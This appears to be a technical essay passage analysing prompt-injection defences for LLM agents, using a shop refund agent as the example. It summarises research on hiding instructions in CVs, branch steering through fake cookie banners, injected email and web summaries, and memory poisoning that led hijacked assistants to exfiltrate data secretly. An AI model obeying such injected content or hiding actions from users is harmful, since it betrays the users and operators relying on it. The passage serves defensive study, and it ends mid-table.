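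For job applications, the output that matters is usually whether the candidate advances. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) counts an attack as successful only if it changes that outcome. The benchmark hides instructions in synthetic CVs in nine ways, such as white text and document metadata, and includes paraphrased versions meant to evade filters. With a full set of filters, 16.7% of attacks still succeeded. When the CV was kept in a separate channel from the screener's instructions, none of the tested attacks succeeded, even without the filters.

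A job candidate can attack an AI screener by giving it instructions or by inventing work experience. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025) treats these as separate attacks, along with invisible keywords and hidden changes to the job's requirements. Fake work experience contains no instructions, so a screener that perfectly separates data from instructions will still read it as data and may rate the candidate higher.

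A false entry is easier to catch when it is hidden from human readers. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) describes a detector that first looks for text human readers can't see, then asks a model whether that text is malicious. The detector could expose an invented job in white type, but not one in ordinary black type, which a candidate would use to deceive human readers too.

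### How often attackers hijack current models

Most of the peer-review figures are for models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models are harder to hijack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

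To succeed, an attack had to cause a harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, also hide it from the user, so some hijacks didn't count. But participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for, advantages few real attackers would have. The rates per attempt also look more reassuring than the results per scenario, because participants eventually broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them.

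Later models did better still on a benchmark that allows repeated attempts. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) quotes attack success rates of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 against Claude Opus 5, compared with 3.1% and 20.0% against GPT 5.6 Sol. If each attempt on Sol independently had a 3.1% chance of success, about 38% of attacks would succeed within 15 attempts. The lower actual figure suggests that some cases are much harder to break than others, so an attacker can't rely on retrying alone.

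Results outside benchmarks vary even more. Willison (2026) describes a challenge in which people tried to get an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 to reveal a secret by sending it 6,000 emails, and none succeeded. A few months later, Willison reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on "auto mode", a protection for users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Rehberger says the attack works 80% of the time.

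The quality of the attacker explains part of the difference. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 AI agents work together on each attack. The agents shared notes and their best results, and could test up to 320 attempts per scenario. The researchers used Gemini 4 Argon as the attacking model and measured how many of 100 scenarios each target withstood.

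| Target | Withstood the first 150 attempts | Withstood all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

When weaker Gemini models attacked, Argon withstood the first 150 attempts in all or nearly all scenarios, so its apparent robustness depended heavily on the attacker. The researchers had switched off Google's defences outside the model, so these figures describe the models alone, not Google's products.

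A customer can't send a shop 320 emails about one lamp and study the reader's response to each. But if the shop uses a public model, the customer can test attacks on that model first. An attack developed on a different model may also work. In the competition, attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against other models between 44% and 81% of the time.

In all these tests, the attacker tried to make an agent take an action or reveal something. A quarantined reader has no tools, and an attacker only needs to make it write a false value. In the swarm experiment, at least, the attacker's goals were harmless tool calls unrelated to the user's task. The researchers chose them because a model may refuse a harmful action out of general caution, even after an injection has confused it about whom to obey. Writing 9 instead of 6 doesn't look harmful either, so that experiment's results are probably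 a better guide to typed fields than tests with obviously malicious goals.

The scoring also counted an attack as successful only if the model called the right tool with every number and yes/no argument exactly as the attacker wanted. In one scenario, the model had to record a particular blood pressure and heart rate. An attacker who hijacks a model can therefore often choose its exact output. A reader may be even easier to manipulate, because it was going to fill in the field anyway and a false number doesn't add an action that looks out of place, but this is a guess that the experiment didn't test.

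### Whether falsehood is a separate problem

Jacob and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares based on social media posts. Even with typed fields, someone could mislead it by flooding the site with negative posts about a company. They again accept the harm but distinguish it from prompt injection, and there is a good case for the distinction. The posts don't override any instruction, a human trader could fall for them too, and the remedy is better evidence about the company. It would be unreasonable to expect a defence against prompt injection to detect every lie.

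The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet also support the distinction between prompt injection and false data, since resistance to one did not bring similar resistance to the other. If the two problems need different remedies, a system that blocks prompt injection may still have no defense against false data.

The distinction between prompt injection and false data is also less clear in practice. When a prompt injection makes the reader return 500 for the lamp, the privileged agent receives false data. If the attacker asks for only $30, the fields are identical to those from the email with false information, and the privileged agent cannot tell which attack occurred. Similarly, in the typed shopping agent, a fake review and a review that hijacks its reader can both produce a support score of 0.

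Some attacks combine the two. OpenAI reproduces a 2025 email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT. The email posed as a follow-up to a meeting, listed tasks, and falsely stated that the assistant had authority to retrieve employee records. The attack worked in half of the tests. OpenAI drew on the way companies protect human staff from deception, rather than treating such attacks as a separate class. A company expects some customers to lie to its support staff about refunds, so it uses software to limit how much the staff can pay out. That limit works whether a customer deceives an employee or hijacks a model.

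A rough calculation for the lamp shows why both problems matter. If the shop's reader were as hard to hijack as Opus 5 on the benchmark that Schneier quotes, one attempt at a $500 refund would be worth 0.2% of $500, or $1 on average. At the rate for GPT 5.6 Sol, it would be worth $15.50. If the shop believes half of the customers who falsely report a broken lamp, each false report is worth $15 on average. If the shop's code caps the refund at the price of the item, a hijacking attempt is worth 6 cents at the first model's rate and 93 cents at the second's, while a false report is still worth $15.

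## Yes/no answers and categories that choose the agent's next action

Capping the refund at the item's price limits how much the agent can pay for the lamp, but not whether it pays. Suppose the privileged agent turns the shop's refund rules into a short program before it receives any email:

```
if eligible is "no":
    refuse the refund
else if reason is "damaged" or "not delivered":
    pay the amount to the card on file
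else:
    pass the case to an employee
```

An ordinary interpreter then runs the program on the fields from each email. One email in the earlier example thanks the shop in its visible text and hijacks the quarantined model with its hidden text. The hijacked model returns "yes" for the "eligible" field and "damaged" for the other, so the program pays $30. Without the hijack, "eligible" would be "no" and the program would refuse. The attacker has not added or changed a step, but the false "yes" decides which of the shop's own steps runs.

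Foerster and colleagues use the term "branch steering" for an attack that feeds the agent a false observation so that it takes a harmful path already in its plan. A category works like a yes/no answer but allows more possible paths. The agent should send a customer who no longer wants the lamp to an employee, who might ask for the lamp back before refunding the money. If the "reason" field contains "damaged" instead of "changed mind", the agent refunds the money immediately.

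Control-flow integrity doesn't prevent this, because every action still belongs to the plan. Jacob and colleagues let the quarantined model read anything because, they argue, it "has no control over action selection". The model can't add to the agent's list of possible actions, but its answer can still determine which one the agent takes, as in the refund program. Qu and colleagues require every action to trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user. The false refund also passes that test, because the shop told the agent to pay eligible claims.

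Information-flow researchers use the term "implicit flow" for this kind of influence, where a value affects what happens next without being copied anywhere. The danger depends on which actions the value can trigger. A single yes or no can determine which of two greetings the agent sends or whether it pays out $500, so the number of bits in an answer is a poor guide to the harm it can do.

### Plans with a branch for every guess

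Foerster and colleagues studied computer-use agents, which operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. In their isolated design, the privileged agent writes its program without ever seeing the screen, so it has to guess what might be there, such as an open browser, an empty desktop or a cookie notice covering the page.

In this planning method, called NOVA, the program tests each guess before acting on it. The quarantined model describes the screen, and another call compares that description with a prediction, such as "a cookie notice is visible", and returns OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN. The branch for that result often ends in a click at coordinates that the quarantined model also supplied. NOVA's plans are much longer than those AgentDojo requires, because AgentDojo's tools return structured data, which leaves less to guess.

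| Average per plan | AgentDojo | Computer use, basic instructions | Computer use, NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |
| Branches that depend on the quarantined model | 1.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 |

The isolated agent needs these branches to get much done. On 60 tasks that an agent running a small open model could complete without isolation, the isolated version completed 11 within three attempts with basic instructions and 35 with NOVA. NOVA also roughly tripled the number of branches that depend on the quarantined model. An attacker might falsify the answer at any of them, so the added branches make the agent easier to steer. About half of a typical plan consists of fallbacks that don't run in a given session, and a harmful fallback could go unnoticed in ordinary use.

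The plan also has to specify what happens when an answer is unclear. In one plan that Foerster and colleagues reproduce, the program treats a click with an unknown result as a success and continues. That is reasonable for browsing the web. In the refund agent, an attacker who couldn't get a "yes" might still get an "unknown", so that answer should send the request to an employee and never trigger a payment.

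Branch steering is possible whether the privileged agent writes the whole plan in advance or one step at a time, because a false yes/no answer would mislead it either way. The researchers tested both versions. The step-by-step version, in which the agent reads each answer and then writes only the next step, completed 40 of the 60 tasks within five attempts, against 39 for the full-plan version. It used 29.6 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, while the full-plan version used 1.88 times as many.

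### A fake cookie notice and a doctored banner

An attacker needs some idea of an agent's plan to steer it. Foerster and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the task and can roughly predict the plan. Whole plans varied a lot between runs, but some routines recurred because the privileged agent's instructions prescribe them. For example, plans for web tasks include an early check for a cookie notice.

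The simpler attack is an advertising banner that imitates a cookie notice. When the program asks the quarantined model to find the button that dismisses the notice, the model returns a point inside the advertisement. The agent clicks there and lands on the attacker's site. Advertising companies usually check where a banner leads, so the researchers also tried sending the agent first to a harmless site that doesn't check its own banners' links. This works because the program looks for a cookie notice on each new page without knowing which page it has reached. The attack sometimes failed when the program searched specifically for a button, since a static image banner can't contain a real one.

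The other attack altered the pixels of a banner on drugs.com, a medicine information site. The user wanted the site's database of natural products. The altered banner made the quarantined model choose a link to a particular drug and explain that the drug was a natural product. The agent clicked a genuine link, which made the error harder to spot than a click on an advertisement.

The agent in these attacks lacked some of the protection that its underlying design allows. CaMeL and the system by Costa and colleagues both include data-flow policies, which restrict what a tool may do with untrusted data. A policy might stop the agent from emailing a confidential document to an unauthorised recipient. Foerster and colleagues deliberately left these policies out. It is hard to write a policy for clicks because a click has no fixed meaning, and the same click can open a tab or transfer money. They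 describe the result as a worst-case baseline. It shows what isolation alone fails to block, but is little evidence of how CaMeL would perform with good policies. The shop could write such policies more easily, because its refund tool has an explicit order and amount.

Instead of policies, the researchers tried two redundancy checks. In the first, another model compares the proposed click with the page's underlying structure, a list of its elements and their labels. In the second, a model from a different company examines the screenshot together with the quarantined model's answer.

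| Check | Attack | Attacks flagged | Harmless tasks with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page structure | fake notice in a static banner | 6 of 10 | 4 of 17 |
| Second model | fake notice in an HTML banner | 5 of 10 | 3 of 17 |

An agent that misses about half the attacks and interrupts a fifth of harmless tasks is not well protected, though the samples are small and the false alarms accumulated over up to five attempts per task. Almost all the false alarms came from real cookie notices that the checking model mistook for fakes.

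The page-structure check relied on the label "Advertisement", which Google places around static banners. An advertiser who supplies HTML can replace that label with one for a cookie notice, so that the page's structure also falsely identifies the banner as a cookie notice. The doctored banner got past both checks, even with settings that favoured security and produced many false alarms.

### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

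Foerster and colleagues hoped a second model would help because earlier research had found that images built to fool one model rarely fool another. But the second model's agreement shows only that the answer fits the screen, so neither attack needed to fool it in that way. The fake notice looks like a cookie notice to any model that examines the screenshot. With the doctored banner, the second model sees a real link, a plausible reason to click it, and some visual noise in an advertisement.

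Images that fool several models are also more common than the researchers hoped. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) altered images using only open models, then showed them to five recent commercial ones. On average, 66.7% of the images made a model describe the subject the attacker chose. The rate was 75.6% for Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Since both received the same 1,000 test cases, at least 568 of the images fooled both. A banner in one part of a screenshot would probably succeed less often, because in this test the attacker could alter the whole image and the models only had to write a short description.

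Models also share ordinary mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli converts this overlap into a number of independent votes. For $k$ models whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$,

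$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. By the same formula, a pair of them is equivalent to 1.44, and adding more similar models could never raise the total above about 2.6. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations among more accurate models and among models from the same developer, so replacing both models in a pair with more accurate ones could make their agreement less informative.

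People disagree about many of Kohli's items, and nobody designed the items to deceive. An attacker who searched for inputs that the models misjudge together would do more damage than these figures suggest. In the shop example, the attack could succeed even if a second model made no mistake, because that model would read the same false story about the lamp.

### How much the isolated design helps

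*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) introduces STEER-Bench, a benchmark for this problem with 101 tasks in nine domains, including bank transfers, warehouse logistics and changes to drug doses. Some tasks appear with several attacks, for 199 attack configurations in total. The researchers could run 74 of these configurations on agents without specialised features, and they judged success by what the agent did in the simulated environment.

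On those 74, attacks succeeded 67 times (90.5%) against an ordinary agent and 65 times (87.8%) against the isolated agent with NOVA. Each configuration ran once per agent, so this two-case gap could easily vanish or reverse in a second run. Both agents read the screen with the same small open model. The ordinary agent also planned with that model, while the isolated agent planned with GPT-5, which is much stronger and never saw the attacker's content. The stronger planner made almost no difference, presumably because the attacks worked through what the small model reported.

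Isolation still helps against other attacks. In the same study, the isolated agent blocked all 51 attacks tested from OS-Harm, a benchmark in which injected text tries to make the agent do something outside its task. STEER-Bench concentrates on attacks that an isolated agent was never expected to stop.

Zingrillo and colleagues use "branch steering" for any false observation that leads to an unauthorised result within the plan, including a wrong value on the right branch. A false refund amount counts just as a false "eligible" does, so the 87.8% also doesn't measure how often a false "yes" sends an agent down the wrong branch. Of the full set of 199 attacks, 26 change only a value and 24 change only the destination.

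One group of nine attacks tried to make the agent do something outside its plan, and 89% succeeded against the isolated agent, even though isolation should make this impossible. They probably succeeded because the plan consists largely of clicks. If the quarantined model supplies the wrong coordinates, a planned click can start an unplanned operation. Control-flow integrity therefore guarantees less for an agent that clicks buttons than for one that calls named tools.

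### Limits attached to each branch

Zingrillo and colleagues' own defence, COBRA, lets false observations influence which branch runs but limits what the agent can do in that branch.

1. The privileged agent writes a branching program from the user's request. It also receives descriptions of the available tools and of the operations that websites offer, if the user has approved them.
2. Ordinary code lists the program's actions and branches.
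3. The privileged agent's model attaches limits to each branch, specifying which sites and tools the agent may use there and which values it may send.
4. Only now does the agent start reading untrusted content. The quarantined model reports each observation in a fixed type, such as a date or a price, and the interpreter picks a branch.
5. The software activates that branch's limits, along with those of any branch that contains it. The limits lapse when the agent leaves the branch.
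6. Proxies, which are programs between the agent and the network, check each web request and tool call against the active limits and block any that break them.

The attacker can't loosen the limits, because the software fixes them before the agent reads anything the attacker wrote. Checking requests also helps when it's unclear what a click will do, because even a disguised button sends a request to a particular site, often with an amount or a recipient in it. If the active branch permits a price of $40, the proxy blocks a request for $80.

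None of the 199 attacks succeeded against COBRA. With the relevant protection switched off, 174 of them (87.4%) succeeded. So most of the attacks failed because of the protection, not because of some other obstacle or the model's own resistance.

COBRA kept 97% of benign utility, and its limits wrongly blocked legitimate actions in 4 of 138 runs without an attack. These figures exclude requests with missing information, where the agent should stop and ask the user. The loss of utility looks larger on general computer work. With Claude Sonnet 5 in both roles, COBRA completed 38.8% of 361 tasks within five attempts, while an ordinary agent using the same model completed 51.0%. Most of that loss probably comes from planning without seeing the screen.

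The limits can be only as precise as the descriptions. Unless the user has approved a list of a site's operations, COBRA can restrict which sites the agent contacts but generally not what it does there. On the WASP benchmark, 14 attacks tried an unauthorised operation on a site that the task already used. All 14 succeeded when COBRA limited only the sites, and none did when it also had a list of operations. Websites rarely publish such lists, so the researchers built a crawler to draft them. Its drafts covered every operation needed for 18 of 25 web tasks. A shop can more easily describe its own refund tool.

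### A false condition on a permitted branch

COBRA does not check whether a branch's condition is true. Suppose the shop's payment branch lets the agent use only the refund tool, only on the customer's own orders and for no more than the item's price. If the hijacked model returns $500 for the lamp, the proxy blocks the payment. If the model returns $30 and a false "yes", the payment meets every limit and goes through. The payment to the customer who lied about the lamp also goes through.

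Whether this counts as a security failure depends on what the shop authorised. If its rule is "refund damaged items", refunding an intact lamp breaks the rule, and COBRA doesn't detect the violation. If the rule is "refund customers who report damage", the same payment is authorised, although the shop still loses $30. The researchers had to settle what each user had authorised before they could score an attack, but a real shop may never have considered the difference between the two rules.

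COBRA partly addresses this by prompting the user before it finalises the plan. It does so when the planner detects that permission for an action depends on a condition only untrusted content can establish, or when the request lacks an important value, such as a delivery address, that no trusted source supplies. It prompted the user in 20 of 22 cases with missing information.

Zingrillo and colleagues then tested what happens after the user replies, on 11 tasks with a simulated user. When the user supplied the missing value, the agent completed 10 of the 11 tasks when there was no attack, and no attack succeeded. When the user told it to rely on the record on file, it stopped safely every time and completed none of the tasks. The shop is closer to the second case, because it can tell the agent in advance whose statements to accept, but not whose lamp is broken. If an employee has to judge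 each claim, the agent saves little work.

A model writes the limits, and they also have to match what the user authorised. The researchers wrote the correct limits by hand for 30 cases and compared them with COBRA's. COBRA's limits allowed and blocked the right operations in 28 cases. Of the other two sets, one was too strict and one allowed an unauthorised operation. That error rate would be worrying for an agent that writes a new plan for every request, but a shop that uses one program for every refund email can have a person check the program's limits once.

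Each check also covers only one request. COBRA doesn't count repeated operations, so a customer who sends the same false claim five times could receive five permitted refunds of $30. To prevent this, the shop's payment software would have to check whether it had already refunded the lamp.

How much an attacker can achieve with a false answer depends on what else the attack requires. Foerster and colleagues argue that stealing money through a computer-use agent is hard because the user's task must already include a payment and the attacker must falsify at least two answers consistently, such as the locations of the recipient field and the confirm button. The refund agent lacks most of these obstacles because its program always contains a payment, the money goes to the attacker's own card, and one hijacked model fills in all the fields at once. The shop can restore an obstacle by changing the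 branches, for example by sending a "yes" on any item over $100 to an employee instead of the refund tool. A false "yes" on an expensive item would then put the customer in the employee's queue without triggering a refund.

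## Summaries and other free text

An employee reviewing an expensive claim will want to know more about what happened than "damaged, yes". The summary field could provide that detail, but it is free text, and the risk depends on where the text goes. The privileged agent might read it before deciding on the refund, the software might paste it into an email or the customer's record without showing it to the agent, or the employee might read it before approving the payment.

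### When the privileged agent reads the summary

If the privileged agent reads the summary, a hijacked quarantined model can again send it instructions. Asking the quarantined model to use its own words doesn't filter them out.

Rewording does break attacks that add a string of meaningless tokens to a request, and *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) traces paraphrasing to a defence against them. The strings depend on their exact tokens, so a paraphrase that keeps the request and drops the string stops the attack. An instruction in ordinary language can still get through, because it works through its meaning, which a good paraphrase preserves. Paraphrasing can also lose details from complicated text and adds a delay, because the main model can't start until the paraphrase is finished.

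ChatGPT's browsing feature had a split much like the dual-LLM pattern, but with free text passing between the models. According to the security company Tenable (2025), ChatGPT handed web pages to a separate model, SearchGPT, which had no access to the user's memories or conversation, and then read SearchGPT's answer. Text that Tenable's researchers planted on a page made SearchGPT end its answer with a prompt, which ChatGPT followed. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers also found a way to hide the prompt from the user, and that one of their attacks began with a user asking for a summary of a blog.

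Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* describes a version that plants lasting instructions in ChatGPT's memory and can leak what the memory contains. Tenable listed it as unpatched. SecurityBrief Asia's *Seven ChatGPT flaws expose user data to attack, Tenable warns* (2025) reports that OpenAI had fixed some but not all of the seven flaws by November 2025. The demonstrations show that an injection can cross from an isolated reader to the main model, but they don't measure how often it would.

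Even when nothing has hijacked the quarantined model, its summary can mislead the privileged agent, because summarizing can easily drop words like "probably". Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested mem0 and LangMem, two products that give agents long-term memory by using a model to rewrite conversations as short facts. The test conversations contained a passing remark that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion to administrator. Both products turned the remark into a plain fact every time, while a control that stored the conversation word for word never did.

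Kwon then tested five models that controlled access to a system, three of them from 2024, by putting the false claim directly into their prompts. When the claim was stated flatly, every model gave Alice unauthorised access on 81% of requests. Adding "probably" cut the rate to zero for the two Claude models and to between 24% and 40% for the others. The 81% reflects the mix of requests in the test, so the drop is more informative. Attributing the flat claim to an official record made no difference.

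In the shop, a customer might write, "I think someone on the phone said I could keep the lamp and get my money back." A summary that reads "Staff told the customer to keep the lamp and expect a refund" would give the privileged agent a much stronger reason to issue the refund. The shop could tell the quarantined model to keep the customer's doubts in the summary, which would help with confused customers. But as Kwon acknowledges, an attacker can write a lie that expresses no doubt.

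Warning the privileged agent about the summary doesn't work well either. When Kwon labelled a poisoned memory as unverified, the models still gave unauthorised access on 28% to 52% of requests, compared with 72% without the label. An explicit order to distrust the memory stopped the unauthorised access, but it also made every model pass every request to a person, even when the memory was correct. A refund agent with such an order would send all its claims to the employee.

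### When the summary stays sealed

Sealing the summary protects the privileged agent's plan, but the attacker may still control what the summary says. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to email today's schedule to their boss. The assistant fixes its plan before it reads the calendar, so text planted in a calendar entry can't make it email anyone else. The planted text can still change the body of the email in any way the attacker likes, and the boss will receive it as a message from the user.

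Suppose the shop's agent emails the warehouse about each damaged item and pastes in the sealed summary. A hijacked reader could turn the summary into a request to send a replacement lamp to a new address. A limit on whom the agent may email wouldn't stop this, because the warehouse is the right recipient. The warehouse staff would probably also trust a message from the shop's refund system more than one from a customer.

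The warehouse might have its own AI assistant, which would read the message as ordinary mail from a colleague. The seal works only inside the system that applied it. This is why Beurer-Kellner and colleagues want the output of an agent that has read untrusted text to contain nothing that could manipulate later agents and no links that could leak data.

The shop can avoid most of this by having an employee write a sentence in advance for each of the four reasons, then building the email from the order number and the matching sentence. The warehouse needs little else. Where free text is unavoidable, the email can present it as the customer's own account, so the recipient at least knows who made the claim.

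### When a person reads the summary

In the last step of Willison's original design, the Controller shows the user the quarantined model's summary, so the attacker's words reach the user without passing through the privileged agent.

*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes such an attack on email summaries in Google Workspace, which a researcher had submitted to 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI. The email contained instructions in invisible text. When the recipient asked Gemini for a summary, Gemini added a fake Google security alert, with a warning that the recipient's password had been compromised and a phone number to call. The email needed no link or attachment, so a spam filter had little to detect.

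Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025) reports that Google continually trains its models against such instructions, removes suspicious links from summaries, and asks for confirmation before actions such as deleting tasks, according to the company. The training might stop this attack. Removing links would have left the phone number in place, and no confirmation would have been triggered because Gemini only had to write a sentence. Google also said that nobody had yet used the trick in real attacks, according to Android Central's *Turns out Gmail's AI email summaries aren't as secure as we thought*.

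The consequences are more direct when the person reads the summary to approve something. Suppose a customer claims a refund for a $200 mirror, and the claim goes to the employee's queue because the mirror cost more than $100. A hijacked quarantined model writes that the customer sent photographs of the broken glass and that a colleague has already checked them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, and a tired reviewer is most likely to read the summary instead of the email. If the employee approves the claim, the shop's records will show that a person reviewed it, so the payment will look better supported than if the agent had made it alone.

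Showing the email next to the summary would expose many hijacks, though not a lie in the email's visible text.

### Summaries that an agent reads later

A summary can also cause harm after the email is gone. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a classification of prompt injections, has a separate category for those that request a lasting change to an agent's state to influence future tasks. Stored summaries are a convenient place for such a change. Long-running agents run out of context, so they periodically summarize their history, drop most of it and continue from the summary, a process called compaction. Other agents save a summary at the end of each session and load it at the start of the next.

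*SPA* gives an example in which a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and remember its details, which include an attacker's account number. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice they discussed yesterday. The request comes from the user and the account number comes from the agent's memory, so a filter has no new outside input to inspect. *SPA* proposes keeping stored values sealed from the planner and having each summary inherit its source's integrity label.

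Unit 42, the threat-research team at Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated a delayed attack on a travel assistant built with Amazon Bedrock Agents. At the end of each session, a model summarises the conversation, and Bedrock places the summary among the agent's system instructions in later sessions.

1. The user gave the assistant a link to the attacker's web page, which contained hidden instructions aimed at the summarising model.
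2. The assistant answered normally, so the user saw nothing odd.
3. The summarising model copied the attacker's instructions into the summary.
4. Days later, the user returned to book a trip. The assistant made the booking and secretly sent its details to the attacker's server.

Amazon's template required an XML summary with the content sorted into named topics. The model followed this format by putting the attacker's instructions under an invented topic.

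Unit 42 used the default templates and left Amazon's optional filter, Guardrails, switched off. Amazon replied that turning on the filter's policy against prompt attacks provides effective protection. Unit 42 agreed that this would stop the specific attack and did not consider the problem a flaw in Bedrock itself. The filter still has to detect each attack.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured how often a poisoned document could plant a false memory about the user. They used one model to write and refine a reusable attack text and another to critique its failures. In one setup, the assistant saved its own memories. In the other, a separate model monitored the interaction and selected what to save, much like a quarantined model that returns free text. Some of the intended memories concerned the user's preferences and beliefs, and others actions, such as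 where to upload files. The table gives the share of attempts that planted the intended memory.

| Assistant | Preferences, saved by assistant | Preferences, saved by separate model | Actions, saved by assistant | Actions, saved by separate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
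| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

Having a separate model save the memories lowered every rate, but for most of these assistants more than half of the attacks still got through. When a user later raised a related subject, the system retrieved the false memory at least 90% of the time. Agents with tools then acted on it in 60% to 89% of cases. When the subject was unrelated, the system retrieved it in 3% to 18% of cases.

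A stricter, automatically refined system prompt reduced the rate for preferences on Kimi K2.6 from 95.0% to 6.2%, but an attack tuned against that prompt raised it to 64.6%. On Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the prompt remained effective against the tuned attack. These models date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may do better.

Being more selective about what to store only partly protects an agent. *MemPoison* (2026) describes an attack designed to get through the step where a memory system selects what to keep. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that agents do better on long tasks when they save and retrieve memories more readily, but that this also gives attackers more openings.

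A memory can mislead even when it contains no instruction and its claim is plausible, because the later agent can't tell who made the claim. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested seven ways of writing memories on each of seven models, using claims the user had never confirmed, such as a third party's report that the user lives in Seattle. On average the models kept 26% of these claims, but about two-thirds of those lost the limits that came with their source, as when the report became "The user lives in Seattle". Agents given such memories took the action the user had not authorised in 50.3% of cases.

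Better instructions to the memory writer helped. When Zhan and colleagues told models to keep a particular claim, its source limits disappeared in 55.8% of cases. The rate fell to 9.9% when they also told the models to preserve who had made the claim, with how much certainty, and whether the user had endorsed it. A hijacked writer would presumably ignore those instructions.

Agents also invent permissions without any attacker. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) had small open-weight models hand over tasks partway through, and the next agent learned about the task only from the summary. False permissions were rare, appearing in 0.1% of one model's summaries and 1.3% of another's in the later tests. But replacing them with neutral filler reduced unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and from 17 to 11 in a later set of 48.

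Half of the 42 false permissions that Chu traced in those tests followed a comment from someone who had no power to approve anything. A customer has no such power either, but if an email about the lamp claims that the customer never has to return damaged goods, the shop's summary might record this as a fact about the account. In June, a refund agent reading the account history would find the exemption in what look like the shop's own notes. The style of the notes may make this worse, since Ye and colleagues found that a model internally represents text written like its own reasoning as its own.

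Companies already try to plant such memories. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, meant to make AI assistants remember a company as a trusted source or recommend it. Most were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Microsoft counted attempts and noted that their success varied between assistants and over time. It said it had added protections to its own assistant, Copilot, and in several cases could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported.

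A quarantined model wouldn't stop these buttons, because the link puts its text in the user's own message box and the privileged agent receives it as a request from the user. To block them, the software would have to treat text from a link as untrusted until the user has read and confirmed it.

The shop can limit delayed attacks by storing only each claim's order, amount, date and outcome, and by taking these from its payment records. A later agent would learn that the customer has had three refunds this year, but would not see anyone's explanation for them.

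### Whether the worst outcome is an incorrect summary

NCC Group, a security consultancy, is less concerned about summaries. In its example, one model can manage a shopper's account and make purchases, while another, with no tools, summarises product reviews. If a review contains an injection, the damage is "limited to an incorrect summary", whereas a single model with both jobs might make a purchase.

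NCC Group adds the condition that the software must treat the summary as untrusted and show only a placeholder to the model that has tools, including in later turns of the conversation. ChatGPT's browsing feature and Unit 42's travel assistant both lacked this protection, and in both cases the injection caused actions.

The condition is hard to maintain in a conversation. A shopper who has read the summary may ask the assistant to buy "the second one it mentions", but the assistant will see only a placeholder. If the shopper pastes the sentence from the summary into the chat, it arrives as trusted input. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that users sometimes paste an attacker's text into a prompt without realising it.

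Even with the placeholder in place, an incorrect summary can still harm the user. One review that hijacks the summarising model can make 200 bad reviews sound glowing, and the shopper will then confirm the purchase willingly. The fake Gemini alert also relied only on an incorrect summary to deceive. NCC Group argues that people are not at serious risk of prompt injection and that a user probably won't confirm an unwanted purchase. A person won't obey hidden text as a model might, but a false summary can change which purchase the person wants.

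NCC Group's claim therefore holds if no model with tools reads the summary, no software acts on it, and the person reading it either has little at stake or can easily check it. The shop can come close to meeting these conditions by showing the summary only to the employee, beside the original email, and deleting it when the case closes. If the employee has to decide from the summary alone, an incorrect summary of the mirror claim is worth $200 to the customer.

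## Measuring how much influence a schema lets through

If the shop shows the summary only to its employee, the privileged agent still receives the other four fields of the refund schema. An attacker who controls the quarantined model can return any permitted combination of values, and there are 4 × 4 × 501 × 2 = 16,032 of them. Security researchers usually convert such a count into a capacity in bits by taking its base-2 logarithm. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the capacities of the fields add up to the capacity of the whole schema.

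| Field | Possible values | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|
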